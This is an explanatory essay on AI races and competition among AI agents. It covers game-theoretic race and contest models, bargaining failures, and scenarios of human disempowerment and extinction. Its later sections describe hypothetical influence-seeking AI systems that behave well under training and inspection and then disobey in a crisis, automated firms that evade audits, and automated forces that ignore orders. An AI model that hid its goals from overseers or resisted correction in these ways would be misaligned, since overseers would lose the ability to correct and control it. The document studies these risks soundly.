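The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the safety level, or zero if the formula gives a safety level of 1 or more. When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, which makes the chance of disaster 50%. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the chance rises to 80%. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory riskier.

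More information also increases the danger. If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. A leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| What teams know | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
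| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams to a race sometimes makes it safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability strongly affects who wins, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

The result depends heavily on enmity, as the table shows. High enmity between states is plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning by Hendrycks and two co-authors that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

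The result also depends on how much speed a team gains by skimping on safety. If μ were 2 instead of 1, differences in skill would matter more, and two teams who knew nothing about each other would choose complete safety even at maximum enmity. If precautions did not slow a team down, no team would have a reason to skimp, and there is some evidence that safety need not reduce market share. The model also has teams choose their safety levels only once, so they can't watch a rival slow down and then do the same.

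### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper he first circulated in December 2025, studied a later decision, when a developer must either deploy a very powerful system or wait. The system is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It works as intended with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each of the two players *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

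leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe hurts the follower as much as the leader, so it appears in both payoffs and cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is therefore better than following whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

As an invented example, let *I* be 10, *D* be 100 and π be 80%. If the system is worth 30, the leader expects 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, and the follower expects −20. The leader is worse off deploying the system than if it did not exist, but would be even worse off as the follower. Tan calls the range of system values where this happens the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 12.5, above which leading is better than following, to 37.5, where the leader breaks even. If the catastrophe were ten times as harmful (*D* = 1,000), the lower limit would stay at 12.5,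 but the upper limit would rise to 262.5.

A developer that believes it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Deploying first would reduce the expected loss by 10, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy even a nearly worthless system. In this version of the model, greater fear of catastrophe speeds up the race.

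Tan proposes two remedies. A regulator could make the leader liable for twice *D* if its system proved unsafe, or a treaty could guarantee the loser part of the prize. With the numbers above, a liability of 200 or a guaranteed share of 40% would delay deployment until the system was worth 62.5, the point at which it benefits the two players combined. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin. He suggests that smaller sums would still narrow the region, and that liability is suited to disasters that people survive.

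The model's weak point is the follower's payoff, which holds only if the rival deploys. If both players wait, there is no catastrophe and each gets zero, which is better than −6. A developer that expected its rival to wait would therefore wait too. On this reading, the suicide region is the range in which each developer does what it expects its rival to do, whether that is racing or waiting, and a larger *D* widens the range in which waiting can last.

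Tan reports a similar result from RAND, an American policy institute, where Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that restraint can be stable when the harm from a misaligned system outweighs the advantage of moving first. He replies that they modelled the choice before a race begins, whereas in his model the race is under way and each side assumes the other is accelerating. This assumption may describe the present well, but it makes the outcome depend on what each side expects of the other.

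### When shared danger leads to restraint

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time and respond to each other. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed rate that neither firm controls. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

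Racing makes profits grow faster but puts them at risk. For example, suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 5% if they kept pace with safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms have higher expected profits when they keep pace once that risk exceeds about 5% a year. Both would then prefer that they both keep pace, but each might still gain by racing while the other does not.

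Fudenberg and Koh worked out when firms would race and when they would hold back, looking mainly at strategies that depend only on each firm's current capability and the current state of safety. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is stable and lasting joint restraint is not. When the risk is moderate, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what they expect of each other. When the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, because a firm would do better to slow down even if its rival did not. A higher risk of disaster therefore deters firms from racing in this model. This is consistent with Tan's result, which concerns how severe a disaster is. Fudenberg and Koh don't vary the severity, since a disaster always ends both firms' profits. Their firms can also pause and benefit from a rival's own reasons to avoid disaster, whereas Tan's follower has to assume that the rival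 deploys.

Other writers also dispute that racing is the best choice whatever a rival does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the payoffs in the usual prisoner's dilemma model. In that model, two countries get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do, but a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country does better by racing, although both would prefer that neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing raises the risk of several kinds of catastrophe, and that winning might not let a country dominate the loser. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise allows a country that loses safely to keep part of what it values, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

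Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the effect of rivalry. In his illustration, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI systems that can automate machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human experts in every field. Under a common limit on the share of computing power that goes to research, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. If only one laboratory keeps to the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

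Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that his laboratories would race at the speed he had assumed, so these figures are not forecasts. The model is more useful for separating two reasons to hurry. Each laboratory wants the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In Gan's main case, the prize accounts for about two thirds of the added risk, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes.

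In these models, the effect of knowing rivals' capabilities depends on whether the players can react to each other. Armstrong and his co-authors find that this knowledge makes a race more dangerous when each player chooses only once, because the leader can work out how much safety it can give up. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain when play continues, since a firm that can see its rival breaking away can respond before the gap grows large. Gan considers sharing the research itself. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. He adds that real publication falls short of this, because laboratories release findings late and keep some private.

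### What carries over to AI agents

The players in these models are the developers of AI systems, and the systems themselves make no choices. The models still apply fairly well to agents that compete on behalf of rival owners. Two trading firms, for example, must each decide how long a person checks their agent's orders. Checking takes time and the faster agent gets the trade, but a market crash caused by poorly checked orders would hurt both firms. Checking corresponds to safety in the models, and the owners are still the players. A common rule on checking would help the firms for the same reason that a common safety rule helps developers.

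The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back only because a catastrophe would end their own profits. Agents competing for themselves might lack that reason, because a disaster for people may not harm them. A war that destroyed data centres would hurt agents too, so they might avoid one. But if people lost control of the economy, the agents might lose nothing. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that lost nothing in a disaster would choose no safety, since precautions would only slow it down.

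It's also unclear whether today's agents behave like the calculating players in these models. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play companies in a race with two to five players. In each round a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move also earned more, but it raised the chance that the player would lose everything if it finished first. An evolutionary model of the two-player game predicts that players will always move unsafely when that chance can reach only 10%, but will start safely and then copy their opponent when it can reach 90%.

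The seven language models that Pham and colleagues tested had no common strategy, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the game. Rewording the game could also change their choices. The results apply only to those models and prompts, but they give a reason not to assume that five agents will race harder than two just because five rational teams would.

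### Contests that use up the prize

Even without an accident, rivals can do harm by spending resources to beat each other. In the standard model, introduced by the economist Gordon Tullock in 1980, several rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and each loses what it spends whether or not it wins.

A rival that spends *x* while the others spend *Y* between them can expect

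*V* × *x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

It keeps spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected prize, which happens when *V* × *Y* / (*x* + *Y*)² = 1. If all *n* rivals are equal, then *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*, and each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Together they spend

*V* (*n* − 1) / *n*.

When two rivals compete for a prize of 100, each spends 25, so together they spend half the prize's value. Ten rivals spend 9 each, or 90 in total, and each has an expected net gain of 1. If they spent nothing and drew lots instead, each would have an expected gain of 10. Competition is called negative-sum when it leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would, as it does here.

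In experiments, people waste even more than the theory predicts. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies of this contest and found that people typically spent 72% more than predicted. Lim and colleagues found that the excess was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. The formula predicts that nine players will together spend 89% of the prize, so an excess of 230% means they spent nearly three times its value.

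Some of this overspending comes from mistakes and some from enjoyment of winning. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, more than 40% of people spent money to win a prize of zero. AI agents may not enjoy winning, but they can make mistakes. A search reported in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) found no published studies comparing language models with people in Tullock contests.

When agents can copy themselves, it is unclear how many rivals a contest has. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) uses a version of Tullock's contest because a bidder can't gain by posing as several bidders. Ten accounts that each spend 1 have the same combined chance of winning as one account that spends 10. A thousand copies working towards a single goal would therefore count as one rival. If each copy came to compete for itself, they would count as a thousand rivals and, by the formula,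 would together spend 99.9% of the prize's value.

The waste also depends on how strongly spending affects the result, and rivals spend less when luck matters more. In a more general version of the contest, each rival's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power *r*, which is 1 in the standard version. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) notes that rivals use up the whole prize, on average, whenever *r* is 2 or more. In a market where the fastest agent gets every trade, *r* would be very high because even a tiny advantage in speed is enough to win.

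Unequal rivals also spend less in total than equal ones. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that players cut back when they face a stronger rival, as theory predicts. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that, under fairly general conditions, two rivals who fight a series of battles always spend less in total than the prize is worth. But *Success functions in large contests* (2024) shows that total spending can exceed the prize's value when the prize is large and costs rise faster than effort.

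Spending in a contest can be productive, as when two companies competing to find a drug produce knowledge that may benefit everyone. The waste is clearer when agents buy processors only to react a millisecond sooner than each other, and it could be very large if they raced to settle space. Rational players in the standard contest still come out slightly ahead, which suggests that wasted effort alone wouldn't ruin them. People outside the contest could lose more, because they have no chance of winning the prize and the agents use electricity, metals and land that people also need.

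### Why rivals may fight when a deal would be better

Fighting is wasteful, so rivals have a reason to agree on a division instead. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fail to do this. His model applies to any two parties that can either fight or share.

Imagine that two equally strong agents both want 100 units of electricity supply. If they fight, the winner gets all of it, but each agent suffers losses equivalent to 10 units. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Any division that gives each agent between 40 and 60 units is therefore at least as good for both as a fight. This range exists because fighting causes losses, and more destructive weapons would widen it by increasing them.

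Fearon argued that private information can still prevent a deal. Suppose that the first agent might secretly be stronger, with an 80% chance of winning. It would then expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a fight and would refuse anything less. The second agent doesn't know which kind of opponent it has. If it offers 70, it gets peace for certain but keeps only 30. If it offers 40, it keeps 60 when the first agent is ordinary, but it faces a fight worth only 10 to it when the first agent is strong. Where *q* is the chance that the first agent is strong, the lower offer gives the second agent

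60 × (1 − *q*) + 10 × *q* = 60 − 50*q*.

The second agent expects more than 30 from the low offer whenever *q* is below 60%. At a *q* of 30%, it expects 45, so it makes that offer and accepts a 30% risk of war. The strong agent can't solve the problem by announcing its strength, because an ordinary agent would make the same announcement to get a better deal.

Shifting power causes a different problem. Suppose both agents know that they are equally strong today, but that the first will have a 90% chance of winning next year. The first may promise to share the supply equally for ever, but next year it could expect 80 from a fight, so it would demand at least that much and leave the second with at most 20. The second can expect 40 from fighting now, so it has a reason to attack while its chances are even, unless the first can bind itself to its promise or hand over something valuable that it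 can't take back.

The same logic applies to states that develop AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the risks of a race, because a country might attack a rival to stop it from getting a system it could use to dominate others. They think this is especially plausible if the rival can't credibly promise not to use the system that way.

Fearon also considered whether wars happen because some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. He gave this explanation less weight because the side that gives up the prize can usually receive something else in exchange. Indivisibility might matter more if agents were competing for permanent control over all other agents, since the winner could take back the compensation.

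AI agents might be better than states at making deals. An agent could let its rival inspect its code or test a copy of it in thousands of simulated crises, whereas a government can't show its rival what it intends to do. Two agents could also build a third to carry out their agreement and give it control of the disputed resources, such as power stations. If each could check the third agent's design, neither would have to trust the other's promises.

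AI agents may struggle to verify each other's plans and strength. People can't yet reliably read a neural network's plans from its internal numbers, and agents may not be able to either. An agent could show its rival one program and run another elsewhere, or promise to behave and then modify itself. It may also be unable to prove its strength without losing it. For example, if its advantage is a secret flaw in its rival's software, the rival will repair the flaw as soon as it finds out. The balance of power between states usually shifts over years or decades, but an agent might double its computing power in months, which would give its rivals a stronger reason to strike early.

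These problems might be easier to solve for agents that run on monitored hardware and change slowly. But even then, a deal between agents would protect people only if people were a party to it. Two agents could peacefully divide the 100 units of electricity and leave none for the towns that used to rely on it.

### How rising prices could displace people

People could also lose necessities without any agent fighting, stealing or breaking a contract. If agents can pay more than people for energy and land, they will buy those resources on ordinary markets.

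Suppose a household earns 100 a year and spends 20 of it on food, heating and shelter. AI agents want the land and electricity needed to provide these necessities, and their demand doubles the price every year. The household's bill rises to 40 after one year, 80 after two and 160 after three. The household then owes more than it earns, even though it has kept its job and savings and its income has not changed.

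Yearly doubling is an extreme assumption, and the outcome depends on how fast the price rises compared with income. If the price rose by 10% a year, the household could pay until the seventeenth year. If the price doubled each year but income grew by 50%, the household could afford necessities until the sixth year. High prices would also encourage companies to build more power stations and farm more intensively, and AI could make both cheaper. The danger is greatest for things whose supply can't grow quickly, such as well-placed land.

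*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models a transition to AI systems that can do every task people do. In the model, if the complexity of human tasks is limited, wages eventually collapse when machines can do all of them. Wages can fall sooner if automation outpaces investment in new capital. Korinek and Suh add that a scarcity of resources that nobody can reproduce may make the fall worse. Such a shortage could therefore reduce a household's pay as well as raise its bills.

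Korinek's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2019) disputes that the process would stop by itself once companies ran short of people who could pay for their products. The paper treats people and AI agents alike as entities that use up resources and supply services. In principle, an economy could consist of agents that produce goods for each other, without any human demand. A chip factory, for example, could sell to agents instead of people at no loss.

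The result changes if the household owns property. Suppose that 20 of its income of 100 comes from land and shares in power stations, and that this part rises as fast as the price of necessities. In the third year the household receives 160 from its property and 80 in wages, so it has 80 left after paying the bill of 160. It could pay the bill even if its wages fell to zero. If only 10 of the original 100 came from property, the household would have 170 in the third year and could still pay, but in the fourth year it would have 250 and could not pay the bill of 320.

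Owners can therefore benefit from the same demand that ruins everyone else, but only if they keep their property. A family that sells its land in a bad year to pay for food will have no protection when prices double again, and may never be able to buy the land back. Many households also own little or nothing.

Taxation could protect households without property. In the third year, such a household is 60 short. Suppose that for each of these households, agents spend 640 on scarce resources, buying four times as much as the household needs. A tax of about 9% on those sales would raise the missing 60. As prices kept rising, the household's wages would cover less and less of its bill, and the necessary tax would climb towards 25%. This calculation assumes that the tax doesn't reduce supply, which is reasonable for land but less so for electricity.

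Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued more generally, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), that under plausible conditions governments could compensate those who lose from AI without discouraging production. More recently, Korinek and Lee Lockwood considered an economy in which autonomous AI systems themselves consume a growing share of resources. Taxes on wages and human spending would then raise too little, so the government would have to tax the AI systems. They compare this to managing a fishery, because taking more now leaves less to grow and provide revenue later. The right tax rate depends on how much people value present income over future income. To collect the tax, people also need enough power over the AI systems and their owners.

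## Scenarios that lead from competition to catastrophe

A mathematical model isolates one mechanism, such as a race or a rise in prices, while a scenario joins several into a sequence of events. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a typical sequence: something goes wrong, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, civilisation suffers a disaster, and people fail to recover. They argue that each step needs its own evidence. For example, if an agent blacked out a city, that would show that agents can cause blackouts, but not that engineers couldn't restore power.

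Competition among agents could start such a sequence in at least four ways. AI-run forces could fight, AI-run firms could outbid people for necessities, institutions could stop needing people, and rival agents could overload shared infrastructure.

### War between AI-run forces

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a hypothetical "flash war" between two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons. Each country sets its system to retaliate with everything it has if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack, and the resulting war kills everyone. In another version, people decide whether to fire, but they have orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack, so the false report has the same result. Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can check the report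 independently and has permission to wait.

The danger arises because each country deters the other with a threat that it must carry out quickly. Neither country wants this war, and the agents aren't acting for themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki also think that a war could result from automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information, without any AI system deciding to start it. They add that AI may improve detection, which might make false alarms rarer.

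Critch also describes a slow war, in which each side reluctantly builds more and more lethal robots to kill the other side's citizens and leaders, until nobody is left. He thinks a slow war gives peacemakers more chances to step in, so it may be less likely to cause extinction. But it could continue as long as factories kept replacing the robots, whereas a flash war ends when the missiles run out.

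Agents fighting for their own survival would have reason to attack each other's power stations, data centres and ports. Many of these stand near cities, so the fighting could kill large numbers of people even if neither side targeted them.

It is much easier to explain how such a war would start than how it would kill everyone. Critch simply supposes that the weapons can. Many people live far from any likely target, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that some groups might adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Armies also need fuel, ammunition and spare parts. As long as people supply these, an army that destroys its own side's population can't keep fighting. The war would probably be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the weapons ran out or broke down while survivors could still farm. It could become existential if automated mines and factories kept supplying machines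 that hunted people, or if the winning agents kept the land and industry that survivors needed to rebuild.

### Whether a compromise would include people

In the bargaining model, rivals of similar strength can usually find a division of resources that both prefer to fighting. Governments, companies and criminal gangs often divide territory or accept common rules for this reason. Capable agents might also develop their own contracts and courts, so powerful agents could trade with each other more than they fight.

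This is a good argument against expecting deliberate wars between equals. It is weaker for false alarms, because two countries may both prefer peace and still not have time to find out that nobody has attacked. It also doesn't cover what happens to everyone outside the deal. In the fastest of Critch's stories, three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid conflict, they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. They never go to war, but people die out because the factories use up what people need to live.

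People would be included in such a deal as long as they controlled something agents needed, such as labour, land or electricity. After losing that control, they might still threaten to damage data centres or power lines, and a weak party that can do expensive damage often wins some concessions. That threat would lose its value once agents could guard their facilities well.

Agents might also respect people's property out of self-interest. If agents robbed people because people were weak, each agent might be robbed too if it fell behind. A rule that protected every owner would remove this risk. However, agents could agree to protect each other's property but not people's. European settlers and their governments enforced property law among themselves while taking land from Indigenous peoples. Such an exclusion is more stable when everyone can see who is protected, and it would be easy to tell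 a person from a program.

Agents might also give up little by leaving people alone. The food that eight billion people eat contains only about 4% as much energy as the world economy uses. But farming takes up about a third of the world's land, and the supply of land doesn't grow with the economy. Agents that placed even a little value on human life might spare that land, but only if competition from their rivals didn't prevent it.

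### AI-run firms that outbid people

Agents could also take land and energy from people by trading with them. Critch's main story, the "production web", begins with software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that it replaces the managers, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies can do business fastest with each other. Companies in materials, construction, property and utilities form a self-sufficient network with factories whose robots can build almost anything. One company then develops software that can improve the management software, and within a few years machines do almost all the work.

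For a long time, people benefit. Workers leave with generous payments, and goods become very cheap. But nobody can tell what goals the companies' software has acquired in training. The companies stop using banks because banks are too slow, which deprives governments of the records they need for an audit. Legal challenges fail because competition law mainly protects consumers from losing out, and these consumers are getting bargains. By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, society depends on them too heavily to shut them down. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and even the oxygen in the air.

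Critch retells the story with some of the steps rearranged. In one version, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries must follow or fall behind. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there even though different people may lead and someone may wander off for a moment. If competition drives the process, closing one company would achieve little because another would take its place.

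*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways such an economy could leave people without necessities. Agents could bid up the price of land and energy, as in the earlier calculation of a household's bills. Companies could also stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. Companies now have strong reasons to serve consumers, whose spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, but those reasons would weaken if that share became very small.

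Suppose a factory makes a medicine for a million customers and has fixed costs of 50 million dollars a year. It can cover those costs by charging each customer 50 dollars a year. If only 100,000 customers can still pay, it must charge them 500 dollars each, and some of them will then stop buying it too. The medicine could disappear even though its ingredients were still cheap.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and then to people who can't afford to survive. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to come late in the process, through controlling how AI enters the economy and making sure people's needs are met.

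The production web depends on owners losing control of their companies. A company whose software faithfully served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient, and it would still use its profits as they wished. The shareholders need food and water, so they would have a strong reason to stop their companies from ruining the supply. In this story, competition leads to extinction only if the companies' goals also differ from their owners' goals and the owners notice too late. Companies that served their owners could still pollute other people's land or leave people without shares destitute, which might kill people on a global scale, but the surviving owners could change course.

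Katja Grace and two colleagues raise a more general objection in *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, published in 2024 by the research group AI Impacts. They accept that competition can push everyone into harmful behaviour. For example, pesticide makers might have to use AI to find products whose damage is hard to trace back to them. But Grace and her colleagues know of no case in which such a dynamic has led to an outcome as bad as an existential catastrophe. They also think AI could improve some of these situations, for instance by giving rivals in an arms race better information about who is ahead.

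Competition has never caused human extinction. This should make extinction through competition among AI agents seem less likely, but not by as much as it would if AI agents depended on people as earlier competitors did. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful institutions that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed because they relied on people to keep them running. Institutions run by AI agents might not have this limit. The historical record also could not contain a human extinction, however great the danger was, because nobody would have survived to record it.

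Governments could keep this catastrophe from becoming existential if they could still tax or seize the companies after the first famines. It would become existential if the companies went on destroying what people needed and governments couldn't stop them, either because the companies could defend themselves or because people depended on them so heavily that shutting them down would cause mass starvation. The loss of oxygen is the least convincing part of Critch's story, since burning all known fossil fuels would barely reduce the amount in the atmosphere. Farmland and fresh water could run short much sooner.

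### Institutions that stop needing people

Governments might be less willing to step in if they no longer needed their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say governments serve people's interests both because citizens can vote, protest and go to court and because governments depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The researchers think this dependence may matter even more than voting, but that people easily overlook it because no state has ever existed without it.

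AI agents could remove this dependence in stages. As companies replaced workers, governments would collect less tax from wages and more from AI profits, so they would have less reason to invest in people's skills. Automated police and armies would carry out orders that people might have refused, and better surveillance could stop protests before they grew. Agents might also write and interpret laws too complicated for people to follow. Elections could continue, but citizens would have lost most other ways to pressure the government. Competition between states would speed this up, because a government that kept people in these roles might fall behind its rivals.

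The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say such states can become less responsive to their people. The precedent is better evidence that people would lose political influence than that they would fall into mass poverty, since several oil monarchies are undemocratic but spend generously on their citizens. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found oil and it still taxes its people heavily. All of these states need people to staff their armies and ministries, so none of them shows what a government would do if it didn't need people at all.

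In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how people could lose influence without noticing. AI systems may become very good at pursuing easily measured goals, such as reducing reported crime, but not at pursuing what people actually want, such as less crime. A police force could then improve its figures by hiding its failures and discouraging complaints. Investors might own more and more wealth on paper while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they were using it to change the world. People might really be getting richer for a while, so they could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down to find out would fall behind economically and militarily.

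Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have less and less influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They compare the cultural side of relative disempowerment to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which use modern tools to make more elaborate art and share it more widely but remain marginal within modern states. If relative disempowerment were permanent and nearly complete, it could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

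They also argue that permanent disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, because people need substantial resources to flourish. This step needs more support. A government that doesn't need people may neglect them, but neglect wouldn't kill everyone as long as people could still grow food for themselves. Extinction would require something else, such as competition for land and energy, to take or destroy the resources they lived on.

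In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would put up with this process for so long. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for describing only feedback that makes things worse. He thinks people would interpret what was happening and organise against it, as they have with earlier technologies, so the process might slow down, split or reverse.

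Kulveit and colleagues explain why opposition might fail. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and a remedy for one problem could worsen another. For example, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would prevent poverty but make people depend on the government. These arguments show only that resistance could fail. Workers who still run ports and power stations can strike, and soldiers can refuse orders. For this route to lead to catastrophe, people in most of the powerful countries would have to wait until they had lost these means of resistance, and there is little evidence about how likely that is.

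Opposition could itself also cause a catastrophe. Jedlička suggests that some of the most serious disruption might come from people reacting to the expectation of very advanced AI. His example is a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. A government that expected to lose control to a rival's agents might similarly attack the rival's data centres, turning a slow loss of influence into a war.

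People would find it hard to know when their loss of influence had become permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions to AI doesn't by itself make the loss permanent, since people might still have the authority to take decisions back and the means to replace the systems. People might discover that they had lost this ability only when they tried to use it. Christiano imagines military leaders who issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. If people could still run farms and power stations without the agents, they might regain control even after a breakdown that killed millions. The loss would become existential if every attempt to regain control depended on systems that no longer obeyed people.

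### Failure of shared infrastructure

Rival agents share power grids, communication networks, payment systems and water supplies, so they could cause a disaster just by making heavy demands at the same time. Suppose a power grid can supply 100 units and normally supplies 80. Ten companies have agents that can each draw another 5 in an emergency. The grid can meet the extra demand from any four companies, but if all ten respond to the same emergency, total demand rises to 130 and the grid may fail for everyone. Each company has a reason to secure extra power for itself, but little reason to pay for spare capacity that its rivals could also use.

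Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between failures that spread from one service to another and common-mode failures, in which one weakness disables several services at once. Common-mode failures are more likely when agents are copies of the same AI model. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that an unusual situation could mislead every copy at the same time. A human supervisor might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, because all the agents would confidently reach the same conclusion and none would report a problem. Competition could reduce this danger if rival companies used different models, but it would help less if most of them bought from the same few developers.

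In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales adds that AI systems could make fewer mistakes than people and still cause more harm, because a single mistake may bring down a highly connected system. He thinks AI could cause a polycrisis even if no one dominates the world, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no agent has an insatiable goal. In a polycrisis, several harms combine to do much more damage than they would separately. His examples of such harms include cyberattacks, disinformation, the spread of biological weapons and unemployment.

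For example, suppose a hospital's backup generators hold enough fuel for two days and lorries regularly bring more. The hospital still has power if only the grid or only the deliveries fail for four days. If both fail over the same four days, it has no power for the last two.

Bales claims only that a catastrophe of this kind is plausible enough to deserve study. He compares his method to the way NASA examines how a mission could fail, and he sets aside benefits such as better defences against cyberattacks. Sienicki and Sienicki note that connections between institutions can also help to contain a disturbance. The harms seen so far are far smaller than a global catastrophe. Bales cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Bostrom and Cirkovic say a loss of $10 trillion, roughly 80,000 times that amount, would clearly be a global catastrophe.

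Most infrastructure failures would harm the agents too, and would end when engineers restored service. A long failure could still be a global catastrophe, but an existential catastrophe would probably require the failure to leave some agents in a stronger position than people.

Christiano gives a reason to think they might. Like the selfish agents that behave well under inspection, a system that sought influence for itself could perform well in training, because good performance would bring it more influence. Many such systems could spread through the economy and behave well for years. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might let them gain more by disobeying than by obeying. Their disobedience would make the shock worse, which could cause still more systems to fail. After the crisis, people would have to rebuild while facing powerful systems they couldn't remove.

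This explanation requires influence-seeking systems to be common. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce them, although he finds it very plausible that it would by default. Smaller failures might warn people in time, but he points out that if people became good at fixing small problems, they might never see a medium-sized failure that convinced them to adopt stronger precautions.

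### How likely researchers think these scenarios are

Adding detail to a scenario can make it more convincing, but it also makes it less likely to come true. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a 33% chance of happening. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of the whole sequence falls to 3%. Christiano accepts this point about his own scenarios: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely."

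A type of catastrophe can be likely even if every detailed version of it is unlikely. If there were 20 ways for it to happen, each with a 1% chance, and no two could happen together, the total chance would be 20%. This is why it matters that Critch's story has the same ending whether software replaces managers or engineers first. But someone could also write 20 stories in which people noticed the danger and stopped it, so we can't judge how likely either result is by counting stories.

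In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and estimate how likely it was that each of several scenarios had caused it.

The survey listed five scenarios: a single hostile system that quickly took over the world, the slow loss of human influence described by Christiano, the sudden failure involving influence-seeking systems that he also described, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median estimate for each was between 10% and 12.5%, while the median for all other scenarios together was 20%. Individual answers varied widely, and each scenario received a probability of 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents weren't confident in their answers,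 with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6.

These figures are the chance that each scenario would be the cause if there were an existential catastrophe due to AI, not the chance that the scenario will happen. For example, someone who put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10%, and the chance that war would be the cause at 12%, would put the chance of an existential war due to AI at only 1.2%. In a separate, larger survey by AI Impacts, the median machine-learning researcher appeared to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%, but that figure covers every route to extinction.

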